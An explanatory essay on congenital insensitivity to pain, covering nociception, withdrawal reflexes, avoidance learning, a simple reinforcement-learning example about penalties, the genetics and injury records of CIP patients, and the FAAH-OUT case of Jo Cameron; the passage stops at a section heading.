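# Congenital insensitivity to pain and whether learned agents need penalties to avoid harm

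## Pain, reflexes and learning from bad outcomes

Congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP) is a group of rare genetic conditions that leave people unable to feel pain from birth. Pain normally makes people pull away from whatever is damaging them, protect the injured part while it heals and avoid the same danger later, so the lives of people with CIP give some idea of how well people can protect themselves without it. Engineers often train AI systems with penalties as well as rewards, and the histories of people with CIP are also relevant to whether a system that never received a penalty would still learn to avoid harm.

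Most children who touch a hot stove do so only once. Whether they would learn to avoid it if it didn't hurt depends on which part of the event we imagine removing, because "it hurt" covers several processes.

### A hand on a hot stove

The heat acts first on nociceptors, specialised nerve cells that fire when a stimulus is damaging or nearly so. Physiologists call this nociception, whether or not the child feels anything. The signals travel towards the spinal cord at 5 to 30 metres a second along A-delta fibres, which have a thin insulating sheath, and at 0.5 to 2 metres a second along C fibres, which have none. A small child's arm is about half a metre long, so the A-delta signal takes a tenth of a second at most to travel along it, while the C signal takes between a quarter of a second and a full second. People feel the difference as a sharp pain followed by a dull, burning one.

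The nociceptive withdrawal reflex usually pulls a hand away from something hot before the person feels the burn. The signal from the skin passes through a short chain of nerve cells in the spinal cord to the muscles that bend the limb. Researchers usually study the reflex in the leg, by applying a painful electric pulse to the ankle or sole and recording the response with electrodes placed over the muscles. *Automated Nociceptive Withdrawal Reflex Measurements Reveal Normal Reflex Thresholds* notes that the pulse strength needed to trigger the reflex generally correlates with the strength at which a person reports pain.

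The details of the withdrawal reflex are less settled than textbooks imply. *Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans* (Thorell, Mahns and colleagues, 2024) set out to test the conventional view that the earliest part of the muscle response comes from touch fibres and only the later part from pain fibres. Because of that view, many laboratories have discarded the early part. *Investigations into an overlooked early component of painful nociceptive withdrawal reflex responses* re-examines recordings that had excluded everything before 90 milliseconds, and reports many early responses that came with just as much pain as later ones. Human skin also contains nociceptors that conduct about as fast as touch fibres, which would explain these early responses.

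Withdrawal reflexes do not require the brain to feel anything. Heat, cold and pressure also trigger them in anaesthetised animals, according to *Facets and mechanisms of adaptive pain behavior*.

A child who hurts a hand feels the pain, hates it, and favours the other hand for some days. This guarding is a decision under uncertainty, because nobody can directly observe whether an injury has healed. *Homeostasis after injury* (Mahajan, Dayan and Seymour, 2026) describes a small simulation of the problem. The agent doesn't know whether it is injured or healthy, so it estimates the probability that it is injured. Activity scores +100 if the agent is healthy and −400 if it is injured, while rest scores −100 if it is healthy and +100 if it is injured. If it had to choose at once, the agent would do better to rest whenever it put the chance of injury above about 29 per cent. It can also probe the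 injury first, which gives it information but loses 4 points if the injury is real. The agent does this when it is unsure enough, which reasonably explains why people keep flexing a sore back even though it hurts.

Weeks after a child burns a hand on a stove, the hand has healed but the child still avoids the stove. The withdrawal reflex cannot explain this, because no heat is touching the skin.

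### Five meanings of "aversive signal"

In the broad sense, an aversive signal is any signal that makes an agent stop, withdraw or become less likely to repeat what produced the signal. People use this term, or a similar one, for five different parts of the stove episode: detecting damage, withdrawing by reflex, finding the sensation unpleasant, learning from it, and knowing that something is harmful.

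Detecting harm, withdrawing from it, feeling pain as unpleasant and knowing what is harmful usually occur together, but each can occur without some of the others. An anaesthetised animal detects a harmful stimulus and withdraws from it without any unpleasant feeling. Patients with fibromyalgia, a condition of widespread chronic pain, have ordinary reflex thresholds but rate the pain as worse than other people do, so the reflex and the feeling can vary separately in people who are awake. In pain asymbolia, usually the result of brain injury, a person recognises pain but is not bothered by it. A child can learn from their parents that stoves burn without ever touching one.

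Learning can also fail when an animal detects harm and reacts to it. *Safety out of control* recounts an experiment in which squirrel monkeys on a leash received shocks. The shocks made them pull vigorously at the leash, and pulling brought the next shock sooner. Stopping would have reduced the shocks, but the monkeys could not stop, because pulling was their defensive reaction to being shocked.

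The table shows what is missing in three conditions. The entries for CIP describe the typical case, since its genetic causes differ.

| | CIP | Pain asymbolia | Local anaesthetic (in the numb part) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting damage | Missing or greatly reduced | Present | Missing until the drug wears off |
| Withdrawing by reflex | Missing or greatly reduced | Spinal circuit intact, though withdrawal may be weak | Missing until the drug wears off |
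| Finding the sensation unpleasant | Missing | Missing or blunted | Missing until the drug wears off |
| Learning from it | Missing for pain; other ways of learning remain | Impaired | No new lessons from pain there; old lessons remain |
| Knowing that something is harmful | Present once learned | Largely present | Present |

Pain asymbolia helps separate the information in pain from the motivation to act on it. Patients can say that a pinprick is painful, but Wiech and Tracey (2013) observe in *Pain, decisions, and actions* that these patients commonly turn up with severe injuries, partly because they do not protect their wounds.

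CIP and local anaesthesia look almost alike in the table, but people with CIP have no earlier experience of ordinary pain to draw on. An adult leaving the dentist with a numb lip has bitten that lip many times before and mostly takes care not to chew it. Young children, who have less of this experience, sometimes chew a numb lip until it bleeds. So a numb adult who stays safe is weak evidence that pain is unnecessary for learning to stay safe, because the adult may have learned from pain years ago.

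### How animals and people learn to avoid

Psychologists distinguish escape, which ends a bad event, from avoidance, which prevents one. In a typical experiment, a dog sees a light, and a shock follows unless the dog jumps a low barrier. After some shocks, the dog jumps as soon as the light comes on.

Early theorists found this hard to explain. A reward strengthens the action before it, but here the action is followed only by the absence of a shock. Shocks are absent at almost every moment of a dog's life, so it was unclear how one more such moment could strengthen jumping. Krypotos, Effting and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidance learning*, trace the best-known answer to the psychologist Orval Mowrer. In his two-stage account, the light first comes to cause fear because shocks have followed it. Jumping then takes the dog away from the light, and the resulting drop in fear is the reward. On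 Mowrer's view, the dog has learned to escape the light, and avoiding the shock is a by-product.

Some evidence from pharmacology fits the division into stages. *Safety out of control* reports that animals given drugs that block D2 dopamine receptors can still learn that a cue predicts a shock, but do not learn the action that prevents the shock. The same drugs also disturb innate defensive behaviour, so the separation is not entirely clean.

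Other findings fit Mowrer's theory less well. Rats learn to avoid shocks that come at fixed intervals without warning, when there is no obvious cue to fear or escape, though defenders of Mowrer reply that the passage of time can serve as the cue. Animals also learn avoidance when the warning stays on after they act, so acting doesn't let them escape it. One possible fix is to suppose that signs of safety reward avoidance. In *Safety signals reinforce instrumental avoidance in humans*, Fisher and Urcelay (2024) had people press a key at the right moment to cancel an unpleasant outcome, and a signal then appeared in its place. They tested whether people would work for that signal in the presence of new, ambiguous cues, and concluded that it had become rewarding.

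The harder puzzle is why avoidance lasts. In a classic experiment that Krypotos and colleagues describe, dogs learned to jump when a buzzer sounded. The experimenters then switched off the shock device permanently but kept sounding the buzzer, and the dogs kept jumping long afterward. Repeating the buzzer without shock normally makes fear fade, so if fear drove the jumping, the jumping should have faded too.

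Martin Seligman and James Johnston proposed in 1973 that the dogs had learned to expect a shock if they stayed and no shock if they jumped. A dog that always jumps never tests what happens if it stays. This explains why therapists treat phobias more successfully when they stop patients from using their avoidance behaviors during exposure, since patients only then find out that nothing happens. The injury simulation of Mahajan and colleagues shows the same problem. When they raised the penalty for probing an injury from 4 points to 16, an agent that had healed preferred to wait, learned little by waiting, and kept believing it was hurt for much longer.

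Habit may also help explain why avoidance persists. *Measuring maladaptive avoidance* notes that avoidance sometimes continues even when tests show that the fear has gone, as a habit would, because habits do not depend on expecting anything. Relief has less support than Mowrer's theory would suggest. In the experiment reported in *Persistent defensive reactivity during extensive avoidance training*, people who had just carried out an avoidance action while the warning cue was still present stayed braced and showed no bodily sign of relief. Avoidance probably depends on several mechanisms whose relative importance varies from case to case.

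A child can learn to avoid a hot stove without first being burned, which is an important exception to all these theories. People can learn avoidance by watching others, by being told, and by inference. In one experiment, participants learned to sort arbitrary symbols into two groups, then received shocks with one symbol from one group. They then avoided other symbols in that group, even though those had never come with a shock. Mice and deer avoid the chemical traces of predators they have never met. An animal likely to die in its first encounter with a predator could hardly learn this avoidance from experience.

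### Reinforcement learning in one example

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent to obtain more reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions.

Imagine a simulated robot that passes a hot plate on every errand and can either touch it or walk past. For each action the robot stores an estimate of the reward to come, and both estimates start at 0. The policy is to take the action with the higher estimate nine times in ten and the other one time in ten, with a coin toss for ties. The designers set the reward at −10 for touching, which is a penalty, and +1 for walking past. After each action, the training program moves that action's estimate halfway from its old value to the reward just received:

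new estimate = old estimate + ½ × (reward − old estimate)

Suppose the coin toss lands on "touch". The reward is −10, and the estimate for touching falls from 0 to −5. The policy now favours walking past, and the first time the robot does so, the estimate for that action rises to 0.5. A second touch would lower the estimate for touching to −7.5, a smaller change than the first because the estimate was already closer to −10. Each change is proportional to the prediction error, the quantity in brackets. If touching had earned 0 instead of −10, walking past would still have ended up with the higher estimate. This suggests that the effect of a penalty depends on the baseline it is measured against.

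Brain-imaging studies suggest that people learn about pain in a similar way. Wiech and Tracey describe one in which volunteers saw two cues in a row before a strong or mild painful stimulus. On some trials the second cue reversed the expectation set by the first, and activity in two brain regions, the anterior insula and the ventral striatum, tracked this change before any pain arrived.

Prediction errors also explain how the absence of a shock can reinforce avoidance, which puzzled early theorists. Many models split the learner into a critic, which estimates how good each situation is, and an actor, which selects actions. Suppose the critic has learned to value the warning light at −10. The dog jumps, no shock comes, and the new situation is worth 0. The error is 0 − (−10), or +10, so the missing shock strengthens jumping. This restates Mowrer's theory as arithmetic and gives another reason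 why avoidance lasts. As the jumps keep succeeding, the light stops predicting shock, its value drifts back to 0 and the errors shrink to zero. The actor then stops learning, but it still prefers jumping because nothing has reduced that preference.

A neural network's policy is stored in its weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Training changes these weights, but it normally comes to an end. Once engineers fix the weights and put the system to use, it acts on what it learned in training. If the robot touches the plate at this stage, it receives no reward and its estimates don't change. Removing penalties therefore has no effect at this stage, though removing them before training starts might have a large one. The numb adult and the person with CIP differ in roughly this way, although people, unlike a network with fixed weights, keep learning all their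 lives.

Engineers can feed a damage sensor's reading to the agent as an observation, like a camera image, subtract it from the reward as a penalty, or do both. In a study of robot movement, *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) separated these roles, using the damage signal as an extra input and a negative reward as punishment. Engineers can therefore decide separately whether a machine detects damage and whether it learns from it, whereas in a child the two arrive together.

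### What a natural experiment needs

It would be unethical to remove infants' ability to feel pain as an experiment. An alternative is a natural experiment, a comparison in which nature rather than a researcher has changed one factor, so researchers can infer its effects. The physician John Snow made a similar comparison in London in the 1850s. Two companies supplied water to the same streets, but only one had moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. Neighbours who were alike in most respects therefore drank different water, and cholera killed far more of those who drank the contaminated water.

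The inference worked because the households had not sorted themselves by health or wealth, water was the main difference between them, and Snow counted deaths among the customers of both companies, which gave him the comparison he needed.

In many families with inherited congenital insensitivity to pain (CIP), both parents carry a single copy of the responsible gene variant and feel pain normally, and chance determines which of their children have the condition. Unaffected siblings are therefore a good comparison group. However, some variants also abolish sweating, which is dangerous in itself, and parents who know about the condition watch the affected child more closely. Doctors also tend to hear of the people who get hurt, while someone who felt no pain and came to little harm might never see a specialist. Finally, the variants usually remove the detection of harm, the reflex to pull away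 and the unpleasantness of pain together, so a burned hand in a child with CIP doesn't show which of those losses caused the injury.

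## Injuries in people born without pain

People with CIP can differ from their siblings in more than the inability to feel pain, which complicates comparisons between them. Some children with CIP also cannot sweat, and they tend to get bone infections easily and have trouble concentrating. Other genetic forms cause other changes.

### How the genes silence pain

George Dearborn's 1932 paper, "A case of congenital general pure analgesia", was the first description of the condition, according to Rodríguez-Blanque, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) in *A Systematic Review of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain, a Rare Disease*. In 1963 A. G. Swanson described two brothers who felt no pain and did not sweat. One of them died of a fever, and his autopsy showed almost none of the nerve cells that carry pain and temperature signals into the spinal cord. Doctors call the brothers' condition congenital insensitivity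 to pain (CIP) with anhidrosis, the inability to sweat. According to *A novel NTRK1 splice site variant causing congenital insensitivity to pain*, Dyck and colleagues included it in a wider classification of inherited nerve disorders in 1975.

Indo and colleagues noticed that mice lacking a gene called NTRK1 resembled these patients, so they looked for faults in the human version and in 1996 reported them in three unrelated patients. Other groups traced CIP to SCN9A in 2006, SCN11A in 2013 and PRDM12 in 2015.

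*Congenital Insensitivity to Pain (CIP)* (2025), an overview from the US National Organization for Rare Disorders (NORD), divides the genetic forms by whether the nociceptors are missing or present but not signalling. They are missing in NTRK1 disease. The NTRK1 gene encodes TrkA, a receptor on young nerve cells, and nerve growth factor (NGF) keeps those cells alive by binding to it. Without a working receptor, the future nociceptors die during development. The nerve cells that drive the sweat glands depend on the same signal and die too, so these patients lack both pain and sweating. PRDM12 acts a step earlier, regulating other genes in the developing sensory cells, including NTRK1. When PRDM12 fails, the nociceptors do not form properly.

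In SCN9A disease the nociceptors are in the right places. SCN9A encodes Nav1.7, a sodium channel that amplifies small changes in a nerve cell's voltage. The cell fires only if such a change grows large enough. Cox, Sheynin and colleagues (2010), in *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain*, put two variants from patients into cultured cells. The altered channels reached the cell surface less often than normal ones and passed no current.

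SCN11A encodes a related channel, Nav1.9, but the variants responsible make the channel too active, and a single altered copy is enough to cause the condition. Sodium keeps leaking in, so the cell's voltage stays raised. Other sodium channels can reopen only after the voltage has dropped, so the cell cannot fire normally. Rarer causes include faults in NGF itself and a ZFHX2 variant in one family, the Marsilis, who still feel some kinds of pain.

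The table draws mainly on GeneReviews' *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview*, part of an online reference work on inherited diseases.

| | NTRK1 | PRDM12 | SCN9A | SCN11A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Die during development | Do not form properly | Present but cannot fire | Present but cannot fire normally |
| Smell | Normal | Normal | Usually absent | No typical change |
| Sweating | Absent | Normal or reduced | Normal | Excessive with one variant |
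| Intellect | Disability in most | Usually normal | Usually normal | Learning difficulties in some |
| Attention and behaviour | Hyperactivity and impulsivity common | No typical change | Restlessness in some families | No typical change |
| Resistance to infection | Weak against *Staphylococcus aureus* | Weak against *Staphylococcus aureus* | No typical change | No typical change |
| Other effects | Poor temperature sense, dry skin | Too few tears | Few | Gut trouble, itching, muscle weakness, late walking |

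SCN9A disease is the best condition for studying the loss of pain on its own, because most patients think, sweat and fight infection normally. But patients who also cannot smell miss smoke and spoiled food, so some of the harm they suffer may not come from the loss of pain.

The evidence on NTRK1 disease is the hardest to interpret. *Congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis (CIPA) in Israeli-Bedouins* (2000) describes 28 patients from a population in which marriage between relatives makes the disease unusually common. Of these, 22 had unexplained chronic anaemia. Patients with the same two NTRK1 variants can differ widely in how severely the disease affects them, according to GeneReviews' *NTRK1 Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*. Some of that variation may come from how families care for them, but no study has separated the effect of care from the effects of chance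 and the patient's other genes.

### Bitten tongues, burns and unnoticed fractures

The injuries usually begin when the first teeth come through. Babies with NTRK1 disease start biting their tongues, lips and fingertips, and some lose part of the tongue. Medical papers call this self-mutilation, which is a harsh name for what may be ordinary teething, since all babies chew their fingers and most stop when it hurts.

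In *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2024) pooled data on 181 people with genetically confirmed NTRK1 disease and found self-mutilation in 135 of them (75 per cent). They counted any symptom missing from a case report as absent, so the true share could well be higher. In *Orofacial manifestations of congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis*, dentists examined 24 children with the disease, on average five years old, and found moderate to severe self-inflicted damage in all of them.

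Biting is about as common in children without intellectual disability. *Congenital insensitivity to pain associated with PRDM12 mutation* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) collected 22 PRDM12 cases, most of them without developmental delay. Nineteen patients had injured themselves, and 11 had damaged tongues or lips. Cox and colleagues describe a British girl with SCN9A disease and normal development who was biting her fingers at six months and later stopped after being taught not to.

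Children born without pain burn themselves once they can walk and reach for things. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion in the non-coding region* (Boughalem, Ciorna-Monferrato and colleagues, 2024) describes a boy with SCN9A disease whose parents discovered his condition at 15 months, when hot liquid burned his face, neck and body and he seemed to feel nothing. Toddlers who feel pain also get scalds like this, because the pain comes only after the liquid has spilled. The boy also repeatedly hit his head and bit himself, and he fractured his skull several times. Pain would have been more likely to prevent these injuries, because each blow would have given him a reason not to strike the next one.

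Cox and colleagues also examined three girls, aged 15, 5 and 3, who had the same Bedouin father. The girls had SCN9A disease and normal intelligence. All three had scars from burns and cuts, had bitten off the tips of their tongues and had pulled out some of their own teeth. Toes were also missing. The girls could feel a light touch and a pinprick, but a hard squeeze of the fingertips or the Achilles tendon did not bother them.

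Fractures can also go unnoticed because they do not hurt. One of the Bedouin girls had a broken shoulder, which her family discovered from the swelling. Another had a broken shin, which was found because she limped. When the British girl broke a bone in her foot at age four, her doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection and did not X-ray the foot for weeks. Cho and colleagues describe a Korean girl with mild NTRK1 disease, who had normal intelligence and did not bite herself. She twisted her ankle at seven, felt no pain and reached hospital a week later with a fracture. Within about a year she had lost a joint in each foot.

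The largest count of broken bones comes from Japan. *Skeletal complications in congenital insensitivity to pain with anhidrosis* (2014) combined 14 patients at one hospital with 77 from Japanese-language articles. Of these 91 patients, 59 (65 per cent) had broken at least one bone, 27 (30 per cent) had dislocated a joint and 22 (24 per cent) had had an infection in a bone or joint. Nine in ten of the fractures were in the legs. Doctors did not know the cause of most injuries, but when they did, it was usually something minor, such as a short fall.

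Diagnosis often comes after years of such injuries. Doctors test for CIP by pressing a pen onto a fingernail with a force of 5 to 10 kilograms, which would make anyone with working nociceptors pull away. According to GeneReviews, many parents of affected children are first suspected of abuse.

### Joints destroyed by ordinary use

A Charcot joint is one that has broken down because the person kept using it while it was damaged. The surfaces crack, fragments break off, the ligaments loosen and the joint slowly collapses. It may swell and turn red and warm, but it hurts little or not at all. The French neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot described the condition in 1868 in patients with nerve damage from syphilis.

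In *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children*, Bonanno, O'Keane and colleagues (2025) give two explanations for these injuries. The mechanical explanation is that a person who can't feel a sore ankle keeps loading it instead of shifting weight, limping or sitting down, so small injuries accumulate faster than the body repairs them. The other is that damage to the nerves that control blood vessels increases blood flow through the bone, which causes the bone to lose mineral until small knocks break it.

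Experimenters in the early 1900s tested the mechanical explanation on cats by cutting the sensory nerve roots that served a limb. Numbness alone did not ruin the joints, but typical Charcot joints appeared when the experimenters also injured the numb limb repeatedly. Bonanno and colleagues think both processes contribute in patients, with weakened bone making the repeated injuries worse.

The damage can start early in childhood. Bonanno and colleagues searched the records of two Paris hospitals for children treated for skeletal injuries of this kind, and six of the ten they found had CIP. Three of the six had nine Charcot joints between them. The earliest, an elbow, appeared at age one, and eight of the nine appeared before the child turned ten. The search looked only for injured children, so it does not measure how many children with CIP avoid such injuries.

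Estimates of how common Charcot joints are vary widely. GeneReviews calls them almost universal in older patients. In *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, Zhang, Sharif and colleagues (2016) write that everyone with SCN9A or NTRK1 disease has at least one by the mid-teens, but the work they cite concerns a family with a fault in a different gene, NGF. The Japanese review found Charcot joints in 26 of 91 patients (29 per cent), though some of those patients were presumably too young to have developed one, and some case reports may have missed them. The evidence shows that Charcot joints are common in adults with SCN9A or NTRK1 disease, but not that everyone develops them.

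These injuries also occur in people without intellectual disability. *Orthopedic aspects of familial insensitivity to pain* describes six members of a family with an NGF variant, all of normal mental ability. Three carried two copies of the variant, and their joints began to break down early in life. The other three probably carried one copy and had milder problems that started in adulthood.

PRDM12 disease is a puzzling exception. Zhang and colleagues studied five adults with it, aged 23 to 57, and found no significant Charcot joints in any of them, even on X-rays. *Silent Suffering*, a report on a family with NTRK1 disease, offers another possible explanation for skeletal damage: nociceptive fibres also help regulate bone growth and repair, so their absence could weaken the skeleton regardless of what the person feels. If missing fibres were the main cause, joints should fail in PRDM12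 disease, where nociceptors do not form properly, and survive in SCN9A disease, where the cells are present, but the reported pattern is the reverse. However, four of the five PRDM12 patients came from one extended family, and two of the five kept some feeling of pain, so the exception may not hold in a larger group.

### What people with CIP die of

The best-documented deaths are from overheating. One of the two brothers Swanson described died after a 24-hour illness in which his temperature reached 109°F (about 43°C). In 1994, Rosemberg and colleagues reviewed 31 patients with CIP and anhidrosis and noted that a fifth had died of extreme fever, most before age three. Feeling pain would have been little help to these children, who overheated because they could not sweat. Rodríguez-Blanque and colleagues describe life expectancy in this form of CIP as generally reduced, and fever could account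 for much of the reduction.

The cause of infections is harder to identify. Cho and colleagues counted recurrent or severe infections in 43 of 181 NTRK1 patients (24 per cent), and Yu and colleagues counted them in 11 of 22 PRDM12 patients. Feeling no pain contributes, because bacteria can enter wounds that patients don't notice or treat. But NGF and its receptor also seem to help the body defend itself against *Staphylococcus aureus*, so some of these patients would probably get more infections than other people even if they felt every cut. One of the Korean patients was paralysed at 16 by an infection around his spine. All five adults described by Zhang and colleagues had lost the ends of fingers or toes to infected minor injuries, and one had lost a leg below the knee, though none had had blood poisoning. These case series give no death rate for infection.

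Reports of deaths from injury are anecdotal. Boughalem and colleagues describe a patient from one of the Pakistani families in which researchers first identified SCN9A disease. He used to put knives through his arms, and he died jumping off the roof of a house. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient With Congenital Insensitivity* describes a 42-year-old Chinese man whose older brother had similar symptoms and died in a severe accident. Without a count of survivors, these two deaths are not enough to estimate the risk of fatal injury, and people who feel pain also die in falls and accidents.

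### Whether injuries become rarer with age

No controlled injury rates exist for people with CIP. Most published series record whether a patient has ever had a given injury, so the share of patients with that injury can only rise as they get older. The series do not count injuries per year of life or compare patients with their unaffected siblings.

The number of people with CIP is uncertain. *Silent Suffering* repeats an estimate for NTRK1 disease of one in 125 million births, which would mean about 65 people alive in the world, but Japan alone has an estimated 130 to 210. Rodríguez-Blanque and colleagues cite a figure of one in 25,000, which would mean more than 2,500 patients in Britain, while GeneReviews reports fewer than 30 people there with any form of CIP. GeneReviews' own estimate of about one in a million is the most plausible of the three, but it too is based on the cases doctors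 know about.

The best evidence that injuries decline with age concerns fractures. In the Japanese series, most fractures happened between the ages of one and seven, whereas children in general break bones most often in early adolescence. Older children with CIP may have learned to be careful, or their parents may keep them away from danger. They may also have calmed down, since GeneReviews reports that the impulsivity and hyperactivity of NTRK1 disease typically improve with age. The pattern could also arise because the series contains few older patients. *Complications in patients with congenital insensitivity to pain and anhidrosis*, a review of 29 case reports, found a mean age of 10.9 years and nobody over 38, and it notes that few reports follow patients for long.

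Biting also seems to decline with age. Three of the five adults described by Zhang and colleagues had lost the tips of their tongues, all in childhood. But dentists file down or remove some children's teeth to stop the biting, which accounts for part of the decline.

The Japanese review found no clear relationship between age and the other skeletal problems. Joints can keep getting worse well into adulthood. The Chinese man with SCN9A disease bit his fingers at age one, had repeated fractures and burns at about ten, and in his thirties developed swelling and deformity in several joints, which badly reduced his quality of life.

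The best evidence on adults comes from Malta, where a single health system allowed surgeons to look for every diagnosed patient. *The Orthopedic Manifestations of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* (Mifsud, Spiteri and colleagues, 2019) describes the nine they found, aged 15 to 58 with a mean of 33.7. Together, the nine had had seven broken bones, 39 operations on their arms and hands, 88 on their legs and feet, and seven major leg amputations. They averaged about 14 operations each, far more than seven fractures would require, and much of the surgery was for ulcers, infections and failing joints.

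All but one of the working-age patients had jobs, and the other had family support and had chosen not to work. The nine patients rated their general health at 72 out of 100 on average. Their arms worked fairly well, with a mean disability score of about 24 out of 100, where 100 is the worst. Their legs worked less well, scoring about 42 out of 80, where 80 is full function. The surgeons who studied their hands suggested that the patients coped well because they had adapted since childhood to gradual damage.

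The Maltese group may not represent CIP in general. Only the two youngest had genetic tests, and all nine had numb limbs, whereas people with the typical forms keep their sense of touch. Some of their ulcers may therefore result from the loss of touch as well as the loss of pain.

### Harms people can see coming and harms they cannot

A child can see the danger of a knife or a boiling kettle before touching it, so a parent's warning can be enough to prevent injury. Knowledge should work best against visible dangers like these. The apparent decline in childhood fractures is consistent with that idea but doesn't prove it.

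Knowing about a danger is not always enough to prevent injury, though. The Chinese man with SCN9A disease took up smoking and often burned his fingers on lit cigarettes. He could tell hot from cold, and he surely knew that a cigarette burns, but a cigarette shortens while the smoker is distracted. Someone with working nociceptors can forget about it because pain will interrupt them in time. Without that pain, he had to keep watching the cigarette. The boy who jumped off the roof could presumably also see how far down the ground was, but nobody can now tell whether he misjudged the drop or was not afraid of it.

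A fracture is sudden, but the worst damage can come later, when the person walks on the broken bone. Knowing that a swollen or red foot may be broken helps at that stage, but even doctors can misread these signs. The British girl's doctors mistook her fracture for an infection.

Joint wear gives even fewer warning signs. People who feel pain shift in their chairs, change their stride and put down heavy bags dozens of times a day, mostly without thinking about it. To do this by following rules, a person would need to know how much load each joint could take that day, and nothing visible changes until the joint has already begun to fail. Two of the Maltese patients developed wrist damage after leg surgery required them to use crutches or manual wheelchairs for long periods. In one of them, the damage destroyed both wrists. The crutches protected the legs by shifting load to the wrists, which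 neither the patient nor, apparently, anyone else was monitoring.

The same patients' injuries suggest that care may protect hands better than feet. Five of the nine had fingertip ulcers, and the four who had none were all especially meticulous about looking after their hands. Care may have prevented the ulcers, or people with milder disease may find it easier to keep their hands in good condition. Eight of the nine had infected toe ulcers, and the surgeons warn that foot ulcers can develop despite meticulous care. This may be because feet, unlike hands, are hidden in shoes for most of the day and carry the body's whole weight.

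People with CIP have to rely on general rules to protect their joints. GeneReviews advises people with NTRK1 disease to avoid jumping and high-impact sports. Zhang and colleagues note that doctors recommend a yearly MRI scan of the skeleton in SCN9A disease, to find damage the patient cannot feel, but not in PRDM12 disease, where they have not found Charcot joints. Doctors learned these rules from the damaged ankles and hips of earlier patients. A child with CIP could hardly have worked them out alone, because the first sign of harm is often a joint that will never fully recover.

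## The FAAH-OUT case: a woman with little pain, fear or anxiety

Doctors usually discover CIP in childhood, after repeated unexplained injuries. Jo Cameron, a former teacher from the Scottish Highlands, was in her mid-sixties before anyone noticed that she hardly feels pain. By then she had married twice and raised two children, and she did not think of herself as unusual. Her life suggests that a person can do well with almost no pain, though she has had many injuries. The cause of her condition is less certain than most news reports imply.

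### Painless operations and unnoticed burns

When Cameron was 66, surgeons in Inverness removed a small bone at the base of her thumb, an operation that normally hurts a lot afterwards. They had numbed her arm with a nerve block, but she still felt no pain once it wore off. Her only painkiller in hospital after the operation was one dose of paracetamol. Her anaesthetist, Devjit Srivastava, sent her to pain geneticists in London and Oxford, according to the BBC's *The woman who doesn't feel pain*.

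*Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes what doctors and geneticists learned about Cameron. She had a hip replaced at 65. Arthritis had badly worn the joint, but she said it had never hurt. After the operation she rated her pain 0 out of 10 every time except once, when she rated it 1. She took paracetamol because staff encouraged her to. Her thumb had also become deformed and was losing its function, without causing pain. Earlier in life she had broken a wrist and had dental work and varicose vein surgery, all without painkillers. In an interview that Science Friday replayed, she said she had planned to ask for pain relief as soon as labour hurt, but her children were born before it did.

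The researchers tested her hands and feet with heat and found her less sensitive than normal to painful temperatures. This is a weaker claim than the headlines, which said she feels no pain. When she eats Scotch bonnet chillies, she feels only a brief, pleasant glow in her mouth. Unlike many people with CIP, she sweats normally and can smell.

She often discovers a burn by smelling her own flesh. She told the doctors that her many burns and cuts healed quickly and left little or no scar. When the doctors examined her, they found multiple scars around her arms and on the backs of her hands.

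At 70 she scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. These questionnaires cover only the previous two weeks, and many contented people score zero or close to it, so the scores alone don't show that she is unusual. More strikingly, she said that she never panics, even in dangerous situations such as a recent road accident. *The Woman without Pain* (2020), a blog post about Ariel Levy's later profile of her in *The New Yorker*, quotes a researcher who asked whether she was nervous about a day of pain tests. She answered that she was never worried about anything.

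Cameron does have unpleasant experiences. Morphine made her vomit for two days, and The New York Times' *How Pain Tolerance and Anxiety Seem to Be Connected* (2019) reports that she has felt sad when people close to her died. She has also had memory lapses for years, often losing a word mid-sentence or forgetting where she put her keys.

### A deletion beside the FAAH gene

The FAAH gene encodes an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule the body makes that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. Anandamide dampens pain and affects mood, fear and memory. If the enzyme is scarce or weak, anandamide builds up.

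Habib and colleagues first sequenced the protein-coding parts of the genomes of Cameron, her mother and her two children. Her son also feels less pain than most people, though more than she does. He and Cameron shared four suspicious variants, but none seemed likely to be the cause. The researchers then searched for missing or duplicated stretches of DNA. One of Cameron's two copies of chromosome 1 lacked about 8,000 bases, the chemical letters of DNA, starting roughly 4,700 bases past the end of FAAH. The missing stretch contained the beginning of another gene, which the researchers named FAAH-OUT. Its sequence resembles that of FAAH, but it probably encodes no protein. Cells copy it into RNA, which can help control other genes.

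Cameron also has a common variant in FAAH itself that makes the enzyme less active. About 26 per cent of copies of the gene have this variant, so roughly 45 per cent of people carry at least one. Her mother and daughter also carry it (Genomics England, *Gene*, 2019), and both feel pain normally.

| | Deletion beside FAAH | Common FAAH variant | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameron | Yes | Yes | Very little |
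| Her son | Yes | No | Somewhat reduced |
| Her mother | No | Yes | Normal |
| Her daughter | No | Yes | Normal |

Cameron's son inherited the deletion without the common variant, so in her the two changes almost certainly lie on different copies of chromosome 1. One of her FAAH genes sits next to the deletion, and the other carries the common variant, which makes the enzyme weaker. If the deletion reduces the activity of the gene beside it, she has no fully working copy, while her son has one. That would explain why she is more affected.

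Blood tests suggested that Cameron's FAAH was underactive. The researchers compared her with four unrelated people, two of whom carried the common variant. She had 2.0 picomoles of anandamide per millilitre of blood, while the others averaged 1.2. Her levels of PEA and OEA, two related molecules that FAAH also breaks down, were about three times as high as theirs. Her level of 2-AG, which acts on the same receptors as anandamide but is broken down mainly by a different enzyme, was nearly the same as theirs. This pattern points to reduced FAAH activity rather than a general disturbance of her blood chemistry. However, the comparison group was tiny, and levels in the blood may differ from levels in the brain and nerves.

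### How the deletion turns FAAH down

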